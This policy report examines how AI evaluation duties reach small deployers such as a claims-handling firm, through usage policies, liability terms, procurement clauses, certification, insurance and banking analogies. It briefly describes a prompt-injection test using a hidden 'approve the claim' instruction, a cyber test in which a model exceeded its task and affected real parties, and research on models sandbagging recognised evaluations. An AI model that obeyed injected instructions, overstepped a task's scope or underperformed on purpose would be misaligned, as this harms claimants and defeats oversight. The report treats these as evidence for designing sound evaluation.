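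The laws on frontier developers and high-risk systems require little of this company. It has not trained a frontier model, and the EU's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims. The first evaluation demands on it therefore come from its supplier.

### What the developer requires

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* classifies deciding the outcome of an insurance claim as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the assistant's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and someone must tell the claimant that AI was involved. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026.

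These requirements now reach further down the chain. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited them to outputs shown to consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The claims company sells only to insurers, so it could have argued that they did not apply to it. The current policy covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual.

As an exception, an insurer can pay a claim in full without prior human review, but reduced or conditional payments still need that review. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a month, pays 700 in full, and needs ten minutes to review each of the others. The reviews take 50 hours a month, compared with 167 hours if staff had to check every claim.

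The exception also limits what the company can learn about its product. If staff review only the 300 unfavourable recommendations, they will find claims the assistant wrongly refused but not those it wrongly paid. The company would also have to review a sample of the 700 favourable recommendations to measure the assistant's accuracy.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes actions in insurance without human review. They contain no general exception for favourable decisions, although a small payment might not count as high-stakes. A company that wants to be able to switch between the two developers' models would be safest designing its system so that a human reviews every claim.

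Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for evaluating whether the outputs suit its use, but set no method or minimum accuracy. The customer must also answer reasonable requests for information about how it uses the model. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* similarly made the customer solely responsible for checking accuracy, and neither developer asks customers for test results.

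OpenAI once checked its customers' products before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making companies wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, according to its policy changelog. It has since relied on automated and manual monitoring for violations. Monitoring can catch a customer that asks for help with a cyberattack, but it is much less likely to reveal whether an insurance adjuster read a file before clicking "refuse", because that happens in the insurer's office.

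### Who pays when the assistant is wrong

Anthropic provides its service "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate. Apart from indemnities, it limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same 12-month limit at OpenAI.

Suppose the claims company pays Anthropic $200,000 a year. After a model update, the assistant recommends refusing hundreds of valid claims, and busy adjusters agree. The insurer spends $2 million on reopening the files, legal fees and penalties, and demands the money from the claims company. The company could recover at most $200,000 from Anthropic, and would probably get nothing, because Anthropic never promised that the recommendations would be right.

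The limit does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's costs if an outsider sues. Anthropic indemnifies customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. In return, a customer must indemnify Anthropic when someone sues over use that broke the usage policy, including use by the customer's customers. If the insurer's adjusters skip the required reviews and a claimant sues Anthropic, the 40-person company could owe an unlimited amount for something its staff did not do. OpenAI's earlier terms made the customer cover lawsuits related to its application even if nobody had broken a policy.

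There is a reasonable argument for placing some of this liability on the customer. A developer cannot inspect every product built on its model and doesn't know the terms of each insurance policy. If it had to pay for every wrong refusal, it would charge all customers more or forbid insurance work. But the customer cannot inspect the model either, and may not be able to prevent the update that caused the problem. A large insurer can negotiate different terms, but a company paying $200,000 a year will probably have to accept the standard ones.

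### Selling to a federal agency

Suppose an American agency that pays flood claims wants to buy the assistant. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to buy language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 (The Government Contractor, 2026). The vendor would have to give the agency enough information to judge whether the assistant complies (Fox Rothschild, *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors*, 2025).

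The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal purchases, then wrote a contract clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. The final clause took effect on 19 October and covers only purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The company's flood-claims assistant fits that description. The clause would normally not apply if the company only used a chatbot to write its own marketing.

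Under the GSA's AI contract clause, a contractor would have to vet its subcontractors and keep a record of the vetting, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It could show compliance partly through written assurances from those subcontractors, and would have 72 hours to report a material violation. Contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles on request, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

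The government can also test the model itself for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. A small supplier benefits if the government pays for the tests, but the supplier could lose the sale over a fault in a model it cannot change.

The most demanding evaluation duty in the clause follows from a reporting requirement. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the outputs less truthful, weakens safeguards or worsens performance. The claims company cannot report a decline it hasn't noticed, so it needs a way to compare the assistant before and after each update.

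It could do this with 300 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Suppose the assistant gets 15 wrong before an update and 24 wrong afterwards. The company should look at which answers changed:

| | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Right before the update, wrong after it | 12 |
| Wrong before the update, right after it | 3 |
| No change | 285 |

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some answers would change even without an update. If the update made no difference, answers should get worse about as often as they get better. A split at least as bad as 12 to 3 would then happen only about 2% of the time, so the assistant has probably become worse.

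Using the same claims twice lets a small company detect a change it might miss by comparing two different samples. Experts would need 100 hours to settle the correct outcomes, at 20 minutes per claim. After that, the company can rerun the test for little more than the cost of computing. It should replace some of the claims from time to time, because an assistant tuned to pass a fixed test may do worse on new claims.

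The company has less control over whether its supplier accepts the clause's demands. If the frontier developer handles the agency's data, the company has to pass the relevant terms on to the developer. The government can override conflicting commercial terms in its own contract, but the small company still has to get the developer to agree. That may be routine if the developer already sells to the government. Otherwise, the company could lose the contract because a much larger firm will not sign.

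GSA made several changes that help with this. The June draft assigned duties according to a subcontractor's role, while the final clause limits them to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, had argued for tying duties to data. If the government ends a contract for cause, GSA also now caps what the contractor owes for shutting down the system at 25% of the affected order. The claims company would owe at most $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

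Private buyers may copy parts of the clause. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends the clause's combination of notice before a model changes, access to the successor and tests run by the buyer, but cautions that a private buyer will not have GSA's bargaining power. The claims company would need these rights from its developer before it could offer them to an insurer. Under its standard terms, Anthropic can end the whole contract with 30 days' notice, which leaves little time to test another model and move to it.

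### Certificates for the company and the product

An insurer may ask for a certificate instead of examining the assistant. The best-known standard for these certificates is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records it uses to control its AI. An outside auditor checks these, normally on a three-year cycle with a smaller audit each year.

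To obtain a certificate, the claims company would have to assess how the assistant could affect claimants and decide how to test and monitor it. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could measure an error rate of 8%, document its reasons for accepting it and still be certified. The certificate gives buyers useful evidence that somebody is responsible for the problem, but they can learn little from it about how often the product is wrong.

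AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents released in 2025, comes closer to testing the product. It calls for outside tests at least every three months, including tests for made-up answers, harmful outputs and resistance to manipulation. For the claims assistant, a tester might hide an instruction to approve the claim in an invoice that a claimant uploads, to see whether the assistant obeys it, which a general certificate would not show.

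The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 standard, also insures AI agents. This gives it a reason to favour tests that predict losses, but it also gains when more companies adopt the standard. A buyer would learn more from the test results than from the certificate alone.

Certification costs vary by auditor and product, but they fall most heavily on small firms, as compliance costs do in banking. An audit that costs $40,000, including preparation, would cost the claims company $1,000 per employee.

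### Insurance exclusions and cover that depends on tests

The company also buys insurance for itself. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A wrongly refused claim usually causes a financial loss, so the company would seek coverage under its professional liability policy instead.

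That cover may shrink too. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. If the claims company's insurer adopted similar wording, the company could be uninsured for mistakes in its only product. An exclusion also doesn't require the company to test its assistant, and it leaves the company with the whole risk however accurate the assistant is.

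Some insurers instead cover AI failures if the tool is assessed first. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the tool to establish what performance the insurer should expect. If the claims assistant was right 95% of the time when the policy began and 85% a year later, the company could have grounds for a claim.

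An insurer that pays out when a system performs worse than it did in initial testing has a reason to test carefully, because an inflated starting figure makes a payout more likely. German banks had the opposite incentive with their internal models. Careful testing is expensive, though, and an insurer that expects a premium of $20,000 will not spend $30,000 on an assessment. It may rely on a questionnaire or refuse cover instead. Small firms, which tend to pay smaller premiums, are therefore the least likely to get insurance that would improve their evaluations.

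### Dangerous-capability tests are not passed down

None of these parties normally asks the claims company to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a network:

| Source of the demand | Main evidence | Who checks | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Human review and notice to claimants | The developer, by monitoring use and requesting information | No test required |
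| Federal agency | Records on subcontractors, notice of changes, test methods | The agency, which can also run its own tests | No test required of the contractor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessments and management records | Outside auditor | No specific test |
| AIUC-1 | Product tests and records of safeguards | Outside testers and auditors | Safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse |
| Insurer | Application answers, sometimes an assessment | The insurer or its assessor | Usually no test |

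AIUC-1 comes closest to requiring an evaluation of how much harm the model could do without safeguards, but it requires safeguards against misuse instead. The claims company might limit the assistant to claims questions and show that it refuses others, but the company doesn't have to measure the underlying model against a capability threshold.

The developers' own rules would make such a measurement difficult. OpenAI permits model evaluation and benchmarking but forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and getting around its safeguards. The company using the assistant can therefore measure how often it misreads a claim, but could lose access for trying to copy the AI Security Institute's tests with safeguards off. The restriction makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a developer cannot easily tell a tester from an attacker.

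Requiring prior authorisation makes less sense for ordinary security tests. Anthropic's policy forbids intentionally bypassing the company's safeguards through jailbreaking or prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) without prior authorisation, but it also allows customers to test the security of systems they operate. A fake invoice containing hidden instructions is a form of prompt injection, so a company that wants to run that test would be wise to get written permission first. A developer that expects customers to evaluate their products should make this permission easy to get.

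### Whether private demands reach the right firms

Contracts can cover firms that the law leaves out, since developers' policies apply to customers of any size. They can also take effect quickly. OpenAI's latest rules took effect 30 days after it announced them on 21 October, while the EU has postponed its main duties for hiring software until December 2027. Losing access to a model could hurt a small company far more than New York City's fine of up to $1,500 a day for a missing bias audit.

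Contracts also cover some technical gaps in the law, such as the gap for distillation in California's frontier law. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models, partly on the grounds that capabilities can transfer without the safeguards. Anthropic requires authorisation to train any AI model on its outputs. These rules protect the developers from competitors as well as the public from unsafe models, so they are a poor guide to what a safety regulator would require.

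The case that private demands produce mostly paperwork is strongest where nobody can see the work behind the document. A developer cannot easily tell whether a human review was careful, much as a correspondent bank could check that a country had adopted Basel III but not how well its supervisors did their job. Developers also earn money from the customers they are supposed to discipline. The agency and the insurer can better insist on accuracy, because they can test the assistant on their own claims and lose money or public trust when it fails.

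Some indirect evidence suggests that purchasing rules favour large suppliers. The contractors' association PSC (2026) objected to the June draft's compliance burdens and asked for a phased start. After the final version came out, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that parts of it could still make it harder for companies to sell to the government. Both groups represent firms that would benefit from lighter terms.

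*(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported on 23 October that GSA had signed its first direct agreement with a small company under a programme for government-wide discounts. The agreement shows that a small firm can qualify. Until then, the programme had dealt directly only with larger suppliers, perhaps more because of the discounts and scale GSA wanted than because of the burden of AI testing.

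The objection about liability has firmer support, because the contracts explicitly transfer it. The claims company can reduce its exposure by testing on old claims, keeping records of human reviews and requiring insurers to cover the cost if their own staff skip those reviews. But testing will not entitle it to keep an older model or to receive compensation from the developer when an update goes wrong. It would have to negotiate for both, and with 40 employees it has little bargaining power.

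## Where the comparison between banks and AI deployers holds and where it fails

The history of bank regulation can support either side of the argument about small AI firms. Someone who wants to spread evaluation duties can point out that small banks came under rules written for the largest ones and mostly coped. An opponent can point to small banks that paid for annual reports and learned little from them. Both arguments assume that AI deployers resemble small banks in six ways:

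1. The rule for the largest firms is settled enough to copy.
2. Small firms carry the same kind of risk as large ones.
3. A test done once can serve other firms.
4. Risk has a common measure.
5. A supervisor can see every firm.
6. A small firm's failure stays small.

Some of these were only roughly true in banking, so the comparison is a matter of degree.

### A rule settled enough to copy

The risk weights of 1988 were partly guesswork, but two accountants working from the same balance sheet would have calculated much the same ratio. A regulator with a small staff could therefore copy the rule and check whether banks met it. The rule also lasted 16 years, with amendments.

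Frontier safety policies change much faster than banking rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) dates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to 24 February 2026 and version 3.3 to 26 May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of the summer, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A firm that copied the February policy would have had an outdated policy within three months.

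The methods for assessing AI risk are unsettled too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

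The review was fairly light. The three reviewers, who work at METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Still, although they accepted the company's answer, the reviewers doubted its method, which is the part another firm would have to copy.

METR reached a similarly mixed result in November, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A bank and its supervisor may disagree about what a loan is worth, but once they agree on the figures, they will not dispute whether a capital ratio of 7.7% is below an 8% minimum.

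Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations, so she has an interest in more research by outside evaluators. But she also warns against the auditing work that evaluators could sell today, which makes her more credible on this point.

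Tests of specific capabilities work better. When a model breaks into a test network on every attempt, few people will dispute that it can do so. Showing what a model cannot do is much harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities because it did not have enough hard tasks.

A practice can spread before it is settled, as the 2011 US guidance on bank models did. The most visible part of that guidance was the yearly report. If frontier evaluation spread in its present state, small firms would probably copy the format of a risk report without having the evidence to fill it.

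### The same kind of risk

Small and large banks both lend out money they have borrowed, and both can fail when too many borrowers default or too many depositors leave. A large bank may also have a trading business, but a rule about ordinary loans makes sense for both. A frontier developer worried about attacks on a power grid has less in common with a law office worried about AI inventing citations.

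The two kinds of risk overlap more when the deployer uses an agent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for expected loan losses:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Suppose two ten-person companies rent the same model, and it misreads one document in 1,000. One is a law office, where a misreading costs $500 to correct and affects one client, so the expected harm is $0.50 per document (0.001 × $500 × 1). The other lets its agent make payments, and a misreading misdirects $5,000 on each of 200 accounts before anyone notices, so the expected harm is $1,000 per document (0.001 × $5,000 × 200).

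The two companies use the same model and have the same number of employees, but one company's risk is 2,000 times the other's because of what each allows the model to do. A small deployer can therefore carry serious risk that a test for dangerous capabilities would not measure. Such a deployer needs to test its payment limits and how quickly its staff notice an error.

The comparison with banks holds best for a firm that modifies an open-weight model. A three-person company that removes the safeguards from a powerful model and publishes the result creates the same kind of risk as a frontier developer that releases the model without safeguards.

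### A test that serves other firms

Two German banks that lent to the same company faced the same risk of default, so an accurate estimate by one would have served the other as well. A risk estimate transfers less easily between two companies that rent the same AI model, because the different instructions, data and tools they give it may expose them to quite different risks.

An accident during testing showed how much a test's set-up can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

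With so few runs, the true rate in that set-up could be from about 11% to 35%. In a sealed network, the model might have attempted the same things but could not have affected anyone outside. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default. The incident is weak evidence about ordinary deployers, who rarely ask a model to break into networks and normally use models with safeguards on. But a deployer that connects a model to the internet cannot assume that a test run offline covers its product.

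Fine-tuning can make an earlier result unreliable too, as the Canadian experiments described earlier showed. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Mehta cites research in which frontier models could deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognised, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic says in its risk report that its own assessment is limited by the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. A small deployer that relies on the developer's results takes on this uncertainty and can do almost nothing to reduce it.

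Some test results carry over to smaller deployers. If a model fails at a task even with good tools, a large budget and its safeguards off, a law office's version is very unlikely to succeed. Developers and government institutes can therefore test a model's capabilities on everyone's behalf, provided later users do not give it much better tools or training. Error rates carry over much less well, because they also depend on each office's files, instructions and reviewers.

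### A common measure

Bank capital works as a common measure because a dollar of it absorbs a dollar of loss, whether the cause is fraud or a recession. AI safeguards are not interchangeable in this way, since a hundred hours of testing whether an AI system will help with weapons does nothing to stop it from wrongly denying someone's insurance claim.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. They measure an agent's risk with a list of acceptable combinations of safeguards rather than a single number. A payment agent might be acceptable with a $100 limit and no human review, or with a $10,000 limit and a person approving each payment. This is a sensible way to think about one product, but it can't be used to rank large numbers of companies.

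Frontier developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. In its report, Anthropic calls one danger "very unlikely", another "somewhat unlikely" and a third "likely to be mitigated", but another company could use the same words for different probabilities. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that some AI harms are deep uncertainties rather than risks, because nobody can calculate their probability or impact. That argument is convincing for loss of human control but much less so for a sepsis warning, which hospitals can check against patients' records.

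Local evaluations have usable measures, such as the share of memos with defects or the share of sepsis cases missed, and a regulator could set a minimum standard for each use. But it could not add a defect rate of 3% to an impact ratio of 0.84, so no single figure could apply to all deployers as the 8% capital minimum applies to banks.

### A supervisor who sees every firm

A company needs permission to open a bank and must then file regular accounts, so American regulators have a list of all 4,000 or so banks and can send examiners to any of them. They have no such list of companies that use AI, because using it doesn't require a licence. In New York City, officials could not tell which employers the city's law on automated hiring tools covered.

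The few frontier developers are easier to watch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside four that had agreed to take part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

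Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this promise and rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. The most important objection is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Redactions illustrate that outside evaluators have less power over AI developers than supervisors have over banks. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Bank supervisors also keep information from the public, including their ratings, but they can order a bank to make changes based on secret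 findings. METR has no such power and has to persuade readers, which is harder without the evidence.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. These conditions would make evaluators more independent, but developers could still ignore their advice. Even a very good supervisor of developers would know deployers only as customer accounts and would not see how the deployers' staff use the models' output.

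### Small failures that stay small

Suppose the $500 million bank from the earlier examples fails. Its owners lose their $42 million, the FDIC pays the insured depositors, and borrowers look for another lender. This may hurt one town, but a bank three states away has no reason to fail in the same week unless it made the same kind of bad loans. Small banks sometimes fail together, as they did in Britain in the early 1990s.

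Deployers that share a model are much more likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have about a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a year. The companies' own mistakes might cause all of the failures. Alternatively, half of the risk might come from the shared model, so that in one year out of 200 a faulty update hits everyone:

| | Own mistakes only | Half the risk from a shared model |
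|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given company has a failure | 1% | About 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | About 10 |
| Chance of 30 or more in one year | Less than one in a million | About one in 200 |

Each company's own records would look the same in both cases. Even with 10,000 companies, the chance that all of them would fail in a given year would still be one in 200. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that when firms share a model, the group's losses have a minimum that remains however many firms join. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this minimum and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand.

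The monograph is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. Its strongest results concern harm that nobody can reverse or stop in time, but many deployers can stop the harm in time. If an insurance adjuster properly reads each file before refusing a claim, a faulty update produces a thousand bad recommendations but few bad refusals. This protection disappears if busy adjusters approve every recommendation they see.

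A shared model also has an advantage, because the developer can fix a fault once for every customer, while banks with similar bad loans have no such remedy. Using several models does not guarantee independence. Mehta points out that developers share training data, cloud providers and testing methods, and that a jailbreak that works on one company's agents may work on another's.

An exemption for small firms is most likely to go wrong here. A regulator that looks at the 1,000 companies one at a time will see 1,000 minor risks. The developer knows roughly how many customers the same fault would affect, so a duty to consider their combined exposure would fit best with the developer.

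### A Basel-style rule for frontier AI

Mehta's proposal, presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, takes the banking comparison more literally than most. It covers only the AI that frontier developers use inside their own companies. One part would send reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches through a government clearinghouse to groups of specialists. The other would require "buffers" of extra safety work, which depend mainly on a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

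effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1, would score 10^25. The higher the score, the more testing, independent auditing and isolation from other networks the developer would have to provide.

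The second measure is the number of hours that experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour through the ordinary customer interface counts as 0.2. A thousand hours of fully independent testing through that interface would count as 200. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

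Mehta expects developers to game these measures as banks gamed their internal models. His remedy resembles the output floor. Developers would publish two scores, their own and one from standard tables, so outsiders could see the gap.

Because the scores are relative, a model's score can fall without the model becoming any safer, and the tables would not solve this problem. If a model has an autonomy score of 0.8 and another company releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's score falls to 0.4 and its compute-at-risk halves. Mehta's plan to tighten the buffers whenever the industry advances quickly might offset this, but only if the buffers were tightened by the right amount.

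Mehta acknowledges that the comparison fails in three ways: nobody can audit a capability as they would a balance sheet, no market constantly reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank can step in if the buffers fail. He also accepts that a critic could accuse the scheme of superficially imitating bank regulation and giving false assurance. He responds by treating the measures as proposals to test in pilot exercises. That is a good defence of a pilot, and also a reason not to extend the ratios to smaller firms yet.

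He would leave small and open-source projects with minimal paperwork. But he suggests later extending the scheme to released products, and developers would then have to find out how far their models reach, probably by asking their customers.

### How much evaluation is proportionate

A less literal approach starts from EU law, which requires every measure to be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) breaks this into three conditions. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it works towards a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no lighter measure would work as well; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

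They apply these three conditions to the largest models, but the conditions also work for a ten-lawyer office. Requiring the office to repeat the UK institute's network test would meet none of them, because the office has neither the unprotected model nor the money, and the developer can run the test for everyone.

A duty to check 200 legal memos is harder to judge. It is clearly suitable, but it may not be necessary if the vendor can pool checks from several offices that do similar work. To decide whether it is balanced, someone has to weigh the harm a defective memo does to a client against perhaps 100 hours of a lawyer's time. Mougán and colleagues acknowledge that regulators still lack a method for deciding how much evaluation is justified.

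Better measurement would not completely settle the question. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values and context. It considers the Commission's requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable and prefers the European Parliament's version, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits. Large companies can work with a standard like that because they have lawyers to interpret it, but a small firm may prefer a cruder rule that makes clear when it has done enough.

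### Auditing the developers

Brundage and colleagues propose an approach closer to a financial audit, in which independent experts with deep access would examine a developer's whole organisation. They also propose levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. These levels could help deployers, who currently have no easy way to distinguish a finding of "low risk" based on a week with the public product from one based on months inside the company.

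Cotra objects that auditors need something definite to audit, and that developers' safety claims are too imprecise to cleanly verify or disprove. She would rather have outside researchers investigate open questions and publish their evidence. That evidence may also be more useful to a deployer than a certificate, since it can show which conditions the evaluators tested.

Other critics worry about the auditors. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Washington digital-rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

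Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay for the audit. A small-scale example comes from New York's hiring law, under which some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

### Six designs for deployers

Regulators could give deployers evaluation duties in several ways, and the banking and AI cases contain evidence for and against each:

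| Design | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Test upstream and pass the results on | The UK's network test, which took five months to prepare and which no small firm could repeat | Epic's sepsis model, which performed far below its advertised accuracy at one health system |
| Set duties by use, not size | EU rules on hiring software, which protect applicants however small the maker is | New York's bias audits, where outsiders could not tell which employers the law covered |
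| Let a modification trigger duties | Canadian experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards | The EU's one-third compute rule, which ordinary fine-tuning never comes near |
| Offer a simple opt-in standard | The community bank leverage ratio, which replaced four ratios with one stricter one | The same ratio, which fewer than half of eligible banks chose |
| Share testing services | Hospitals in larger systems, which test far more than independent ones | New York's pooled audits, which can hide differences between employers |
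| Raise duties in steps | The large American banks, which bunched less at $250 billion, where existing rules tighten, than at $100 billion, where new ones begin | Silicon Valley Bank, which grew faster than its rules |

Upstream testing is the only practical choice for dangerous capabilities. Deployers would get more from the results if developers also stated which version they had tested, which tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. Even then, a hospital could not learn from the results how many of its own warnings are false, so upstream testing is not enough on its own.

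Basing duties on use tracks harm better than basing them on size, but the law needs a test of use that outsiders can check, which New York's law lacked. A better test might be what the software can do without a person's approval, such as reject an applicant or send a payment, which an inspector could see in the product's settings. Some firms would respond by adding a person who approves everything, so inspectors would also have to check how often that person disagrees with the software.

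When a firm modifies a model, a change in behaviour would be a better trigger for a fuller evaluation than the amount of compute used. The claims company in the previous chapter could rerun 300 old claims after each update and do a fuller evaluation only if the answers got significantly worse. A firm that chooses its own test cases has a reason to choose easy ones, much as German banks had a reason to underestimate defaults. A vendor or an outside laboratory could prevent this by keeping some of the test cases hidden from the firm.

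The opt-in standard is the hardest to transfer. It worked for banks because regulators could ask for more capital in exchange for less calculation. A deployer's nearest equivalent may be to promise that a qualified person will decide every important case, in exchange for less testing. In the earlier insurance example, that would more than triple the hours of review, so the simpler rule would cost more. Human review would also be less reliable than extra capital, which absorbs losses even when nobody is paying attention. The low take-up among banks is another reason not to expect much from an opt-in standard for deployers.

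Shared testing has the best evidence behind it for small firms, but it needs funding that does not depend on pleasing the companies being tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. The paper slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators they select, because government institutes also test models. But those institutes concentrate on the most capable models, and few will ever look at a small vendor's claims assistant. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the British government's plan to build a wider market for third-party assurance.

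Stepped thresholds matter less for now, because few deployers face evaluation costs high enough to make them turn away business. If lawmakers introduce steps, the number of decisions a product makes across all its customers would be a better measure than the size of any one customer. A scoring tool used by 200 small banks would then move up a step even though none of the banks did. The steps would also have to take effect quickly, since a software product can triple its users far faster than Silicon Valley Bank tripled its assets.
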